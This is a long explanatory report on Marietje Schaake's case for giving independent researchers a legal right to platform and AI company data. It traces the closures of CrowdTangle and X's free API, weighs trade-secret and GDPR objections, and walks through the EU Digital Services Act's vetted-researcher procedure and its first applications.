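# Marietje Schaake on independent researchers' access to platform and AI company data

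## Who Marietje Schaake is, and how companies closed their data to researchers

Marietje Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford University and writes about the power of technology companies. She argues that these companies should not decide who may examine them. Her argument concerns researcher access, the ability of people outside a company, and not paid by it, to obtain its data or test its systems. For most of the history of social media, companies gave this access voluntarily, while it suited them. In recent years, some of the largest have withdrawn much of it.

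Schaake represented the Netherlands in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. According to GZERO Media, which later ran her video commentaries, she helped launch Europe's net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and pressed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology. Radsch and Schaake's podcast *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (2025) lists her Stanford titles as international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and fellow of the Institute for Human-Centered AI. She also writes a column for the Financial Times. Her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) describes how governments hand basic functions to companies whose workings they often cannot see. In FARSIGHT's *The Tech Coup*, an interview about the book, she said that the more governments do this, the more they lose "the competencies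 necessary to understand how these systems function". She also helped draft the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models (July 2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

### What outsiders ask for

The simplest data researchers ask for is public posts in bulk. A study of how a rumour spreads may need millions of posts, with their dates and counts of likes and shares. Researchers usually collect them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program request data from another. The alternative is scraping, or running a program that copies pages as a visitor would see them. X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok all forbid scraping in their terms of service (Scott and Seiling, *In Critical Condition*, 2025).

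Other questions need data that the public never sees. LK Seiling, who coordinates a Berlin project on researchers' data requests, cited internal documents and records of what individual users saw as examples in Hendrix (2025), *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data*. A researcher can use public data to count how often people shared a post, but needs non-public data to find out whom the platform's ranking system showed it to, or what the company learned from its own experiments with that system.

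An AI model may have no posts to collect, so outside researchers ask to send it large numbers of questions, including some meant to make it misbehave, without the company closing their accounts. Some also ask to examine the trained model itself or its training data.

Auditors and regulators also examine companies. An auditor checks a company against a stated standard and reports whether it passes. A regulator has the legal power to demand documents and punish a refusal. A researcher has no such power and no fixed checklist, but chooses the question, which may be one that neither the company nor the regulator thought to ask. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) lists outside audits separately from data sharing with authorities and researchers in its account of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

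### From open interfaces to price lists

While they were growing fast, social media companies let almost any developer use their APIs. Borra, Peeters and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access in the Post-API Age*, call this the "wild west" period. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, describes a kind of bargain in which outside developers built new services on a platform at little cost to its owner and gained an audience in return. Researchers used the same APIs.

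People with other purposes also used the platforms' APIs. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in 2018, a political consultancy obtained personal data collected through Facebook's API. Platforms responded with stricter vetting. According to Scott and Seiling, the main exception to the stricter rules was a set of partnerships between companies and universities, which admitted a few chosen researchers, mostly from the United States.

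Facebook also acted against people who collected data without its permission. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that documented political advertising on the platform. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that the project had scraped data in breach of Facebook's terms, and that Facebook was protecting users' privacy in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The researchers called the move "disgraceful", as Washington Square News reported in *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021). Facebook needed nobody's approval to stop this study of its own advertising business.

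Twitter stayed open longer. Researchers used its API to study everything from how people respond to weather disasters to how to stop misinformation, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company and before he renamed it X, Twitter announced that it would start charging for API access. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) counts the end of the free academic API among the main losses of the period.

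NetLab UFRJ calculates what it would cost to collect the data for a well-known 2018 study of how true and false news spread. The study used more than 4.5 million posts, plus another 10 million for modelling. Academics could collect them for free until February 2023. Under the prices that followed, the same work would require an enterprise plan at $42,500 a month. With the pay-per-use option X added in 2026, the collection would cost about $72,500 and take more than seven months, because the option is limited to 2 million posts a month.

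NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* reports that X's API covers all public posts, returns them almost in real time and gives reproducible results, but criticizes its price. Just before the 2026 change, $200 a month bought 15,000 posts and $5,000 bought a million, while the free tier stopped at 100. So in 2026 anyone with a developer account can study X if they can pay. The DSA offers another route to access for research on risks in the EU, but X rejected NetLab's request in December 2025 without explaining why.

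### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

Meta's closure of CrowdTangle drew the most protest. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created CrowdTangle in 2011 and offered it to digital publishers such as BuzzFeed and CNN, according to *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (Kerr, 2024). The tool tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram and counted each post's likes, comments and shares, so users could see in real time what was spreading and who had posted it. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and let researchers and news organisations use it for free. They used it to follow Russian influence operations, accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and false claims about COVID-19.

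Facebook encouraged this at first. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, the trouble started in 2020, when a New York Times reporter set up an automated Twitter account that used CrowdTangle data to list the Facebook pages with the most engagement. Right-wing figures such as Dan Bongino and Ben Shapiro regularly led the list. Facebook's executives objected that engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares, is a poor measure of how many people see a post. In 2021 the company began publishing its own reports on the most widely viewed content. These suggested that spam was often more common than politics, though researchers questioned how the company reached that result.

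Meanwhile, Meta stopped investing in CrowdTangle, which made it less reliable, as Axios reported in *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024). Meta also stopped accepting new users. On 14 March 2024, in an update to its *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (2023), it gave the remaining users five months' notice that it was shutting the tool down.

In a letter of 7 May 2024, published by Human Rights Watch (2024), civil society groups and researchers asked Mark Zuckerberg to keep CrowdTangle fully working until at least 31 January 2025, after the US presidential election and inauguration. Fortune (2024) reported that dozens of organisations signed, as did more than 50,000 people across this and other letters and petitions. The European Commission and a bipartisan group of US lawmakers also raised concerns. Meta closed CrowdTangle as scheduled on 14 August 2024, less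 than three months before the election.

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, admits far fewer people. Engadget reported that tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, while the new library had "several hundred" researchers when CrowdTangle closed. Applicants must belong to an academic institution or to a non-profit organisation that does research as a core activity. This shuts out commercial newsrooms, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the library "virtually useless to journalists". In 2024 researchers applied through a social science data consortium at the University of Michigan. A French body, the Secure Data Access Center, now reviews applications, but Meta still sets the eligibility rules. The review takes two to three weeks, and Meta typically takes another two to three weeks to process the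 application.

The library's data has improved. At the time of the closure, it covered personal Facebook profiles only if they were verified or had at least 25,000 followers, according to The Washington Times (2024). By April 2026, Meta had lowered the follower threshold to 100 and added public posts from Threads and WhatsApp channels. The library also reports how often a post appeared on people's screens, a measure that Facebook's executives had said engagement could not replace. Access is free in Meta's own computing environment, and Meta does not ask to see manuscripts before publication.

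The main limits are on what researchers can do with the data. They may download posts only from well-known accounts, such as Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers. Everything they obtain through the API must stay inside a secure computing environment. Meta's own environment, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, also bars other datasets, so researchers cannot compare Facebook posts with posts from X there. Each researcher may retrieve up to 500,000 records a week, and the system wipes the API results every month so that posts users have since deleted or hidden also disappear from research files. Collecting as many records as the 2018 Twitter study would take 29 weeks at that rate, and the monthly wipe would remove the first records long before the last arrived. Researchers can instead choose an environment run by the University of Michigan, but SOMAR's *FAQ* announced a charge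 for it from January 2026.

The best-known evidence of how users reacted to the change is a May 2024 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership body for such researchers. It received 36 responses from 34 organisations, including news outlets, universities and campaign groups. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, reports that 32 of the 36 expected the closure to hinder their work, and that some were thinking of giving up research on Meta's platforms. Eleven had applied for access to the Content Library and four had received it. The sample was small, the respondents had a stake in the answer, and the Coalition was campaigning against the closure, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such trouble was among CrowdTangle's users as a whole. It is more useful as a list of specific faults, though some are out of date.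 Respondents complained that they could not track individual public figures, but the 2026 version lets users build a list of accounts and search only their posts. The complaint about downloads still applies.

### Why the companies closed up

Meta's explanation was that CrowdTangle gave a false picture and that something better was now available. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that the tool "doesn't tell you remotely what is going on on Facebook" and that Meta had built it for a different purpose. But Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook employees had trained her and her colleagues to use CrowdTangle and had been enthusiastic about it, which casts doubt on Clegg's claim about its purpose. There is some support for his claim that it gave a false picture. Cullen, Ellison and Pasquetto (2026), in *Seeing like an API*,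 interviewed 20 academic users and found that the tool's design, including a minimum number of followers below which accounts did not appear, had shaped what they could see and conclude.

Meta told users that closing CrowdTangle would free resources for its successor, the Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal duties on data-sharing and its own privacy standards. In a letter to US lawmakers, Meta said it had been developing such tools since 2020 and adjusting them in response to researchers' comments. The 2026 version of the Content Library supports this to some extent. CrowdTangle's incompleteness was a reason to build a better tool, but Meta could have kept CrowdTangle running until the Content Library had admitted most of its users. The incompleteness also doesn't explain why newsrooms lost access.

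Privacy is a more serious reason, though it applies to some data more than others. Cambridge Analytica obtained private individuals' personal data, whereas CrowdTangle showed public posts and left out accounts with small followings. The Content Library now includes posts by people with as few as 100 followers. Many of them presumably never expected anyone to study them, so a locked environment is much easier to justify for their posts.

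Platforms also have a commercial motive to close their data or charge for it, even if they have nothing against research. Developers train large language models on enormous quantities of human writing, and platforms own some of the largest stores of it. NetLab UFRJ notes that Reddit and X have both resisted letting others train on their users' posts without payment. An interface built for scholars would be just as useful to an AI company.

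Some platforms may also be hostile to research. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute pointed out to Hendrix that Twitter and Facebook, historically the most open platforms, are also the ones researchers have studied most, so a company can reduce scrutiny by closing its tools. Engadget stated in a headline that Meta shut down CrowdTangle because its findings were inconvenient. The order of events since 2020 is consistent with that explanation, but also with Meta losing interest in news and politics, which Axios reported at the time.

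### What Schaake has said about it

Schaake does not seem to have named CrowdTangle, X's interface or the Ad Observatory in any public statement. She criticizes the general practice, and much of her criticism predates the closures of 2023 and 2024. In 2021, just after Apple released a privacy update that Facebook opposed, she said in *Apple vs Facebook, a clash of the tech titans* that she wished social media algorithms were "much more systematically scrutinized by academics or overseen by independent regulators". She said that evidence-based laws and the public's ability to learn both depend on access to data. In *How tech was used to harm democracy on January 6*, Schaake (2022) praised an analysis by the Washington Post and ProPublica of 650,000 Facebook posts from before the attack on the US Capitol. The analysis came a year late, which reminded her of "the opacity of the workings of tech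 companies".

The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign of academics, journalists and civil rights advocates that Schaake helped found, has been more specific. It has no connection with the Oversight Board that Facebook created. The Citizens' *The Real Facebook Oversight Board* lists her as a member and includes among the group's three demands that Facebook "let academic researchers back in". The group called CrowdTangle's closure a "brazen blow to transparency" in a statement that Kerr quotes. Neither text lists her as an author.

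In her own statements, Schaake has most sharply criticized oversight that companies design on their own terms. In 2021 she told Wood, in *Is the Facebook Oversight Board something anyone actually needs?*, that Facebook's Oversight Board was "a great deflector" because the company could claim legitimacy whichever way the board ruled. She wanted rules made democratically and enforced by independent bodies. That October, after the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen had testified to the US Congress about the company's internal research, Schaake said a US federal law should also include data access for researchers, "the way that EU proposals do".

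## Schaake's case for a legal right of access, and the objections to it

Schaake set out the reasoning behind these demands in two short texts. One is a Financial Times column, *Tech groups cannot be allowed to hide from scrutiny*. The other is *Trade secrets shouldn't shield tech companies' algorithms from oversight*, an article that Schaake (2020) published in May of that year with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The column probably dates from around the same time, because it mentions an intervention by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, which issued an opinion on research in January 2020.

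### The argument step by step

Schaake starts from the fact that governments depend on systems they did not build. Her column's examples include software that manages traffic, matches pupils with schools and forecasts drought. This dependence tends to grow. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting the Tech Coup*, that as governments lose the ability to understand such systems, companies can sell them the next product as the remedy.

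Companies therefore know far more about these systems than the people who have to judge them. In the column she points to the investigation of interference in the 2016 US presidential election. Private companies build the voter registers, voting machines and counting software, while social media companies sell advertisements targeted by people's friends, location and shopping habits. Companies hold much of the evidence an investigator would want. In a 2024 GZERO Media interview, *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, she added that cybersecurity companies are largely free to choose which attacks they disclose.

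Companies routinely promise that their AI will be fair, explainable and accountable, but Schaake argues that nobody can test those promises without the underlying data and clear benchmarks. In *AI bedreigt de democratie* ("AI threatens democracy", 2023), she told the Dutch historian Maarten van Rossem that most democracies forbid discrimination, but people cannot know whether a system has discriminated against them if they cannot see how it works. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of computer-generated risk scores. The example is awkward for an argument about companies, because the tax authority ran the scoring system itself and the state kept it secret.

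She doesn't assume access would always embarrass the companies. In the same interview, she said outsiders also struggle to verify the most alarming claims about AI. She told Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, that greater transparency might show that people overestimate the effect of disinformation on public health.

Schaake writes in the column that democratic governments treat openness as the rule and secrecy as the exception, while companies resist explaining their algorithms and business models. Schaake (2025) repeated the charge in *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, a paper she wrote for the Dutch Senate that May. She wrote that companies use intellectual property rights to hide their business models, and that independent academics find it hard to test the companies' claims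 or products. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed, all of them Coalition members, called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier.

Schaake concludes that the law must compel access. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, while she was in the European Parliament, she wrote in *Algorithms have become so powerful we need a robust, Europe-wide response*: "We cannot simply trust – we need to verify." In *The Tech Coup*, she uses a Dutch saying that the butcher should not test his own meat, which GCN Press quotes in *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*

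Companies with a motive to withhold data may still share it, as Facebook did when it offered CrowdTangle free for years. But the Berlin internet research institute HIIG points out that voluntary access is often very limited in scope and depends on the company's goodwill.

The argument has a larger gap at its start. Government dependence is a good reason to open up a system that assigns school places, but a much weaker reason to open up Instagram, which no school or ministry needs in order to function. For social media, Schaake has to rely on the platforms' effect on the public, as she does in the Brookings article.

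### What *The Tech Coup* proposes

The book's main transparency proposal, which Schaake calls the "public accountability extension", deals with government contractors. Any transparency or accountability law that binds a public body would equally bind a company doing that body's work. In an October 2024 interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, she explained how this would affect freedom of information requests. Journalists can request a US agency's records, but they may get nothing if a contractor holds the records and has kept them badly, or is reluctant to release them because it considers them proprietary. Under her proposal, the contractor would have to meet the agency's standard.

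On an episode of CIGI's podcast *CTRL+ALT+Revolt*, Schaake called this her most far-reaching idea and said it still needed case studies. Researchers could use it as easily as journalists could. It would cover a company that supplies software to the police, but not TikTok's recommendation system, because TikTok does not run it for any government.

She also wants parliaments to have an independent technology service, like the legal services many already have, and wants standard reporting on the energy and water that data centres use. Companies often apply to build data centres under false names, so she would require them to identify themselves. These measures would inform lawmakers and the public, but would not let outsiders choose what to examine.

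She came closer to researcher access in *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, a 2024 Project Syndicate interview, where she said that giving academics more data and computing power would support a more fact-based debate. She had told Van Rossem that she and her Stanford colleagues wanted a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public supply of the data and computing power needed to build large models. That would let academics build and study their own models, but not inspect a company's models.

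Since 2025 Schaake has emphasized Europe more. In her introduction to the Dutch edition, *De tech coup* (Atlas Contact, 2025), she wrote that hope now rests on the EU because the United States will not hold technology companies to account, and that the EU faces growing pressure to weaken enforcement. She does not seem to have discussed trade secrets or data protection law as obstacles to research again in 2026.

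### Trade secrets

Companies reasonably fear that giving researchers access could expose trade secrets. A trade secret loses its value once it is disclosed, and a court cannot undo the disclosure. A platform's ranking formula could save a rival years of work or show spammers how to get their posts to the top.

Schaake accepts part of this. In the column she writes that protecting proprietary information from competitors has a place. In the Brookings article she proposes a "middle way" between publishing a business model for everyone and leaving it unexamined. She compares this to Coca-Cola, whose effects on health regulators can assess without the recipe appearing on the front page of a newspaper. The degree of scrutiny would depend on how much data a company processes and how strongly it affects the public interest, though she gives no thresholds.

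The comparison leaves open whether a regulator would read the recipe in confidence or only test the drink. For an algorithm, reading the recipe would mean inspecting code and internal data, while testing the drink would mean feeding the system inputs and recording the outputs. Testing from outside risks exposing far fewer secrets, but it may not show why a system behaves as it does.

Coca-Cola is also much the same in every can, but Schaake told Project Syndicate that technology products are often "highly personalized, ever-changing, and unpredictable". If she is right, a single inspection would soon be out of date, and examiners would need continuing access.

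She also claims that US and EU trade secret laws "fail to clarify exemptions" for algorithms that companies build and governments use. The laws are the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which member states had to apply from June 2018. Both protect information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An algorithm or a dataset can qualify. The owner can sue anyone who improperly obtains, uses or reveals the secret, but both laws allow others to work it out independently.

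The exceptions differ:

- Under the US act, people cannot be held liable for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The act also does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by government bodies.
- The EU directive excuses disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression, including journalism, and disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the public interest. It also leaves intact any other law that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or the authorities for reasons of public interest.

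Schaake is right that neither law has a specific exemption for algorithms used by governments. A researcher who wants to find out whether a system is biased has no wrongdoing to reveal yet, and could not be sure that any of these exceptions applied. But the last exception in the EU directive fairly clearly allows legislatures to order companies to open their systems. The main thing missing in 2020 was therefore a duty to disclose, which weakens Schaake's diagnosis more than her general conclusion. The clearer exemptions she suggests would protect people who already have the information, whereas an access law would require companies to hand it over.

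Access also doesn't settle what a researcher may publish. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. A company that decides alone which passages are secret can remove embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets. Schaake's middle way would need someone independent to decide, and she does not seem to have said who.

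When GZERO Media asked Schaake whether regulation holds back innovation, she conceded that innovation "may have to suffer a little bit" for the common good.

### Privacy and the GDPR

People who post or send private messages on a platform have not agreed to become research subjects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with users' personal data, and companies have cited it when turning researchers away. Schaake replies in the column that companies are using the regulation "cynically to deny scientists access to data sets for research", although lawmakers wrote it to protect citizens from mishandling of their data.

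Other people have made the legal argument in more detail. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, published a study with the European Policy Centre and the University of Amsterdam. The study concluded that the GDPR need not prevent meaningful access to platform data, and used health and environmental research as models for sharing data while protecting privacy. In an opinion, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2020) discusses the flexibility that data protection law allows for genuine research and criticizes corporate secrecy in the technology sector.

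HIIG reads the law more strictly, writing that the GDPR bars platforms from sharing user data with third parties without consent. This overstates the law, because consent is only one of six legal grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data, and a legal obligation is another. The regulation also has special provisions for research, with safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

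The companies may be cautious rather than cynical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Keys to the Kingdom* describes their position as a cautious response to a law they consider unclear, given the penalties. A company that shares data unlawfully risks a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, while one that turns a researcher away usually risks nothing. Even an honest lawyer would therefore advise refusal. An access law changes that advice because it gives the company a legal ground for sharing and penalizes refusal. Schaake's case for compelling access therefore holds even if she has misjudged the companies' motives.

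The Ad Observatory dispute raised the same problem under US law. More than 6,000 volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. Verfassungsblog (2020) cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who thought a Federal Trade Commission order might oblige Facebook to stop such collection, even by universities. Facebook later cited that order itself. Two days after Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021, Samuel Levine, the commission's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote in *Big Tech can’t outrun demands for accountability* that it had reviewed the extension's code and found it sound. The privacy argument was therefore weak in this case, though it would be much stronger against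 a request for private messages, whose senders have not volunteered.

### Researchers who act in bad faith

The Cambridge Analytica case is also the best argument against trusting researchers, because a university post did not guarantee that the data would stay in research. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected the Facebook data through a personality quiz and passed it to the consultancy.

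Schaake doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly. She did tell Albergotti that Europe's data protection rules grew out of the Second World War, when information about Jews was used against them, and that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had profiled some of her colleagues in the European Parliament. But she was explaining European attitudes to regulation, and did not say how a right of access should guard against abuse.

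Others reply that researchers can be checked before they get access and controlled in what they do afterwards. Under the EDPS opinion, the law's flexibility is only for genuine projects that work within an ethical framework and aim to increase society's knowledge. In health research, an independent committee commonly approves each project, and the scientists then analyse the records inside a secure system. A legal right of access can come with conditions like these, and with penalties for breaking them. Kogan's case arguably supports such a law, since Facebook was relying on its own developer terms.

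It is also difficult to decide who counts as independent when vetting researchers. The EDPS opinion notes that the boundary between private-sector and academic research has blurred. Schaake told Hendrix that technology companies shape public debate by sponsoring universities and think tanks. By that reasoning, a vetting body would need to know who is paying for the work, even when the application comes from a university.

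### Whether regulators' powers are enough

Someone could accept all of Schaake's premises and still support giving access only to regulators. Their inspectors have a duty of confidentiality and answer to elected governments. Fewer people would also see the data, which would reduce every risk discussed so far.

The Brookings article fits this position rather well. In it, Schaake wants "the proper authorities" to look inside algorithms, and her Coca-Cola comparison is about regulators. She adds that citizens and politicians need meaningful information, but doesn't mention researchers. In the column, she objects on behalf of scientists who have been refused data. In the later interviews, she talks to Van Rossem about independent scientists and complains to Albergotti that academics, journalists and civil society leaders have no way of looking into how platforms select information. She doesn't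 explain in any of these texts why an argument for giving authorities access also covers the other groups.

Schaake told CIGI that she judges questions of technology governance by legitimacy and accountability. That standard does not automatically justify giving researchers access, since they have no democratic mandate, although they don't govern anyone by studying data. The case for researchers also needs the premise that the public should have evidence that comes from neither the company nor the government. Schaake supplied that premise in 2023, when she told Van Rossem that company control of the information makes both independent analysis and public debate about policy much harder.

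Researchers publish their methods and results so others can check them, while a regulator may have to keep much of what it learns confidential. Researchers can also pursue a question before anyone suspects a breach of the law. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, which came out of a conference in Switzerland of economists, lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists, warns of the risks of making policy without rigorous independent analysis of platform data.

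Outsiders can also watch the regulator. If the EU softens its enforcement to protect a trade deal, as Schaake feared in 2025, an inspector may have to leave a case uninvestigated, but a university team with a legal right to the same data could still publish its findings. Schaake told Albergotti that governments should reassert themselves over technology but need checks of their own, though she did not name researchers as one.

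Ofcom, the UK regulator for online safety, can already demand information from platforms. Parliament has nevertheless passed a law that lets the government create a separate access scheme for researchers, according to Ofcom's *Researchers access to information from regulated online services*. The law does not require the government to create one.

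## The Digital Services Act's right to data, and how it works in practice

Schaake did not help draft the DSA, as she left the European Parliament in 2019 and the European Commission proposed the law in December 2020. She supported it from outside, and in October 2021 she cited EU proposals, mainly the DSA, as a model for a US law. Her views on the details of the access procedure, or on the Commission's fine against X for breaking the rules, are harder to establish.

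The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, and that the Commission has designated as very large. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, names Meta, X, Google, TikTok, AliExpress and Booking.com among the companies that run them. Each company must look for systemic risks, or large-scale risks to society, arising from its service. The law's list of these risks includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Article 40 gives outsiders access to data to study those risks and what the company does about them. The list is broad, but a linguist who wants to study slang on TikTok would probably have no right to data under Article 40.

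### Two routes to data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that is publicly accessible on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. The researcher applies directly to the company, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Applicants need not work at a university, since non-profit organisations also qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and request only the data necessary for their research. Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) reads the paragraph as also letting researchers scrape public data themselves.

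Paragraph 4 covers data that the company does not make public. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the DSA, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides who gets access. An approved applicant becomes a vetted researcher, but only for the project and the data named in the application. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and say who is funding the work. They must show that they can protect the data, that they need all of it, and that the project will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess the measures taken against them. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

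If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a binding "reasoned request". The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, which it can do only if it says that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to supply the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator has 15 days to decide, so a platform cannot turn researchers away just by declaring something a trade secret. Schaake's "middle way" on trade secrets needed someone independent to judge such claims, and the DSA gives the coordinator that job for access to platform data.

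The vetted route could not open until the Commission had written detailed rules. VBB's *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted them on 2 July 2025 in a delegated act (Regulation 2025/2050), a regulation that fills in the details of a law. The act created a single online portal for applications and gave coordinators 80 working days to decide on each one. It also requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, so that researchers know what they can ask for, and provides for mediation if a platform disputes a request. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* adds that the act sets technical standards for the secure environments in which researchers work.

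Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". But the delegated act's preamble gives examples that go well beyond posts, including users' engagement histories, records of changes to moderation, internal documents and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users.

### What auditors can see

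Article 37 also gives independent auditors access to company data. Each very large platform must pay an auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with the DSA. The auditor may enter the company's premises, see all relevant data and ask questions. The verdict is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to set out how it will respond.

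An auditor can see far more than a researcher, who gets only the data that one project justifies. But the auditor works through the law's list of duties for a client that chose it and pays it. Bekavac and Palmieri, doctoral students at the University of St. Gallen, write in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (2026) that auditors have largely confined themselves to checking procedures. They add that X switched auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round. X could not replace a vetted researcher in that way.

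The audits do leave a public record that researchers can use. The reports are long and hard to follow, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a tool that lets people search them with an AI assistant.

### An example: self-harm videos and minors

Suppose a Dutch university team wants to know whether a video platform with its EU base in Ireland recommends self-harm content to minors. The question qualifies because the DSA lists harm to minors and to mental well-being as systemic risks.

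The team would start with public data, since Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to consider first whether that would be enough. It could use the platform's research API to collect videos with self-harm hashtags and count their views and comments. The law sets no fixed deadline for granting this access, and Meta typically takes four to six weeks to admit a researcher to its Content Library. The data would show how much of this material is on the platform and how popular it is, but not how old the viewers were or whether they had searched for a video or the platform had recommended it.

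The team could also open test accounts for invented 14-year-olds and record what the platform recommends to them. That would come closer to answering the question, but the platform may show real teenagers something different from what it shows a few test accounts. Many platforms' terms also forbid the automated data collection this would need.

To study real teenagers' feeds, the team needs to use the vetted route. It could request data on how often the platform recommended each self-harm video to accounts registered to under-18s, and the results of the company's own experiments on reducing those recommendations. The platform might answer that it has no list of self-harm videos and does not have to make one. Meta similarly argued, when the Commission consulted on the delegated act, that companies should not have to create new data. The team could respond by supplying its own list, compiled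 from the public data.

| Step on the vetted route | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the application | The team, with the university's lawyers and data protection officer | No limit |
| Assess the application and decide | Coimisiún na Meán, sometimes after a first opinion from the Dutch coordinator | 80 working days |
| Ask for a change to the request | The platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the change | Coimisiún na Meán | 15 days |
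| Mediate, if the dispute continues | The platform, the regulator and a mediator | Varies |
| Supply the data | The platform | A reasonable period, set in the request |

If every party used its full time and nobody sought mediation, the team would wait almost five months after filing before the platform's time limit for supplying the data began. The platform could also challenge the whole request in the Irish courts, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. To compare two platforms, the team would have to apply twice.

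### The first applications

Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next* reports that 103 of the 116 researchers who answered an Irish survey in spring 2025 intended to file a total of 602 applications through the vetted route in the first year. The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

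Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, expected the first decisions in late February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, report that an application they made with a colleague was refused on 19 February. They had applied on the day the portal opened, to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably supply, and non-public material such as user-reported content and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

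Coimisiún na Meán found that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not shown that it was independent of commercial interests, could keep the data secure or needed all the data it had requested, and had not sufficiently explained what it would publish. It also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because the supporting documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. Two of the three researchers already had experience from a pilot project on Article 40. The researchers largely blame themselves, and conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs the university's lawyers from the start. They also note that they applied before much of the official guidance was available.

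Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators had not approved any applications for non-public data by mid-September 2026. She said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. Bruns (2026) reported her remarks in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a blog post written during her talk.

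Much of this work falls to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to its *Researcher Survey Report* (2025). The regulator encourages research teams to file with their own country's coordinator, but it still has to make the final decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that each badly prepared application makes everyone else wait longer.

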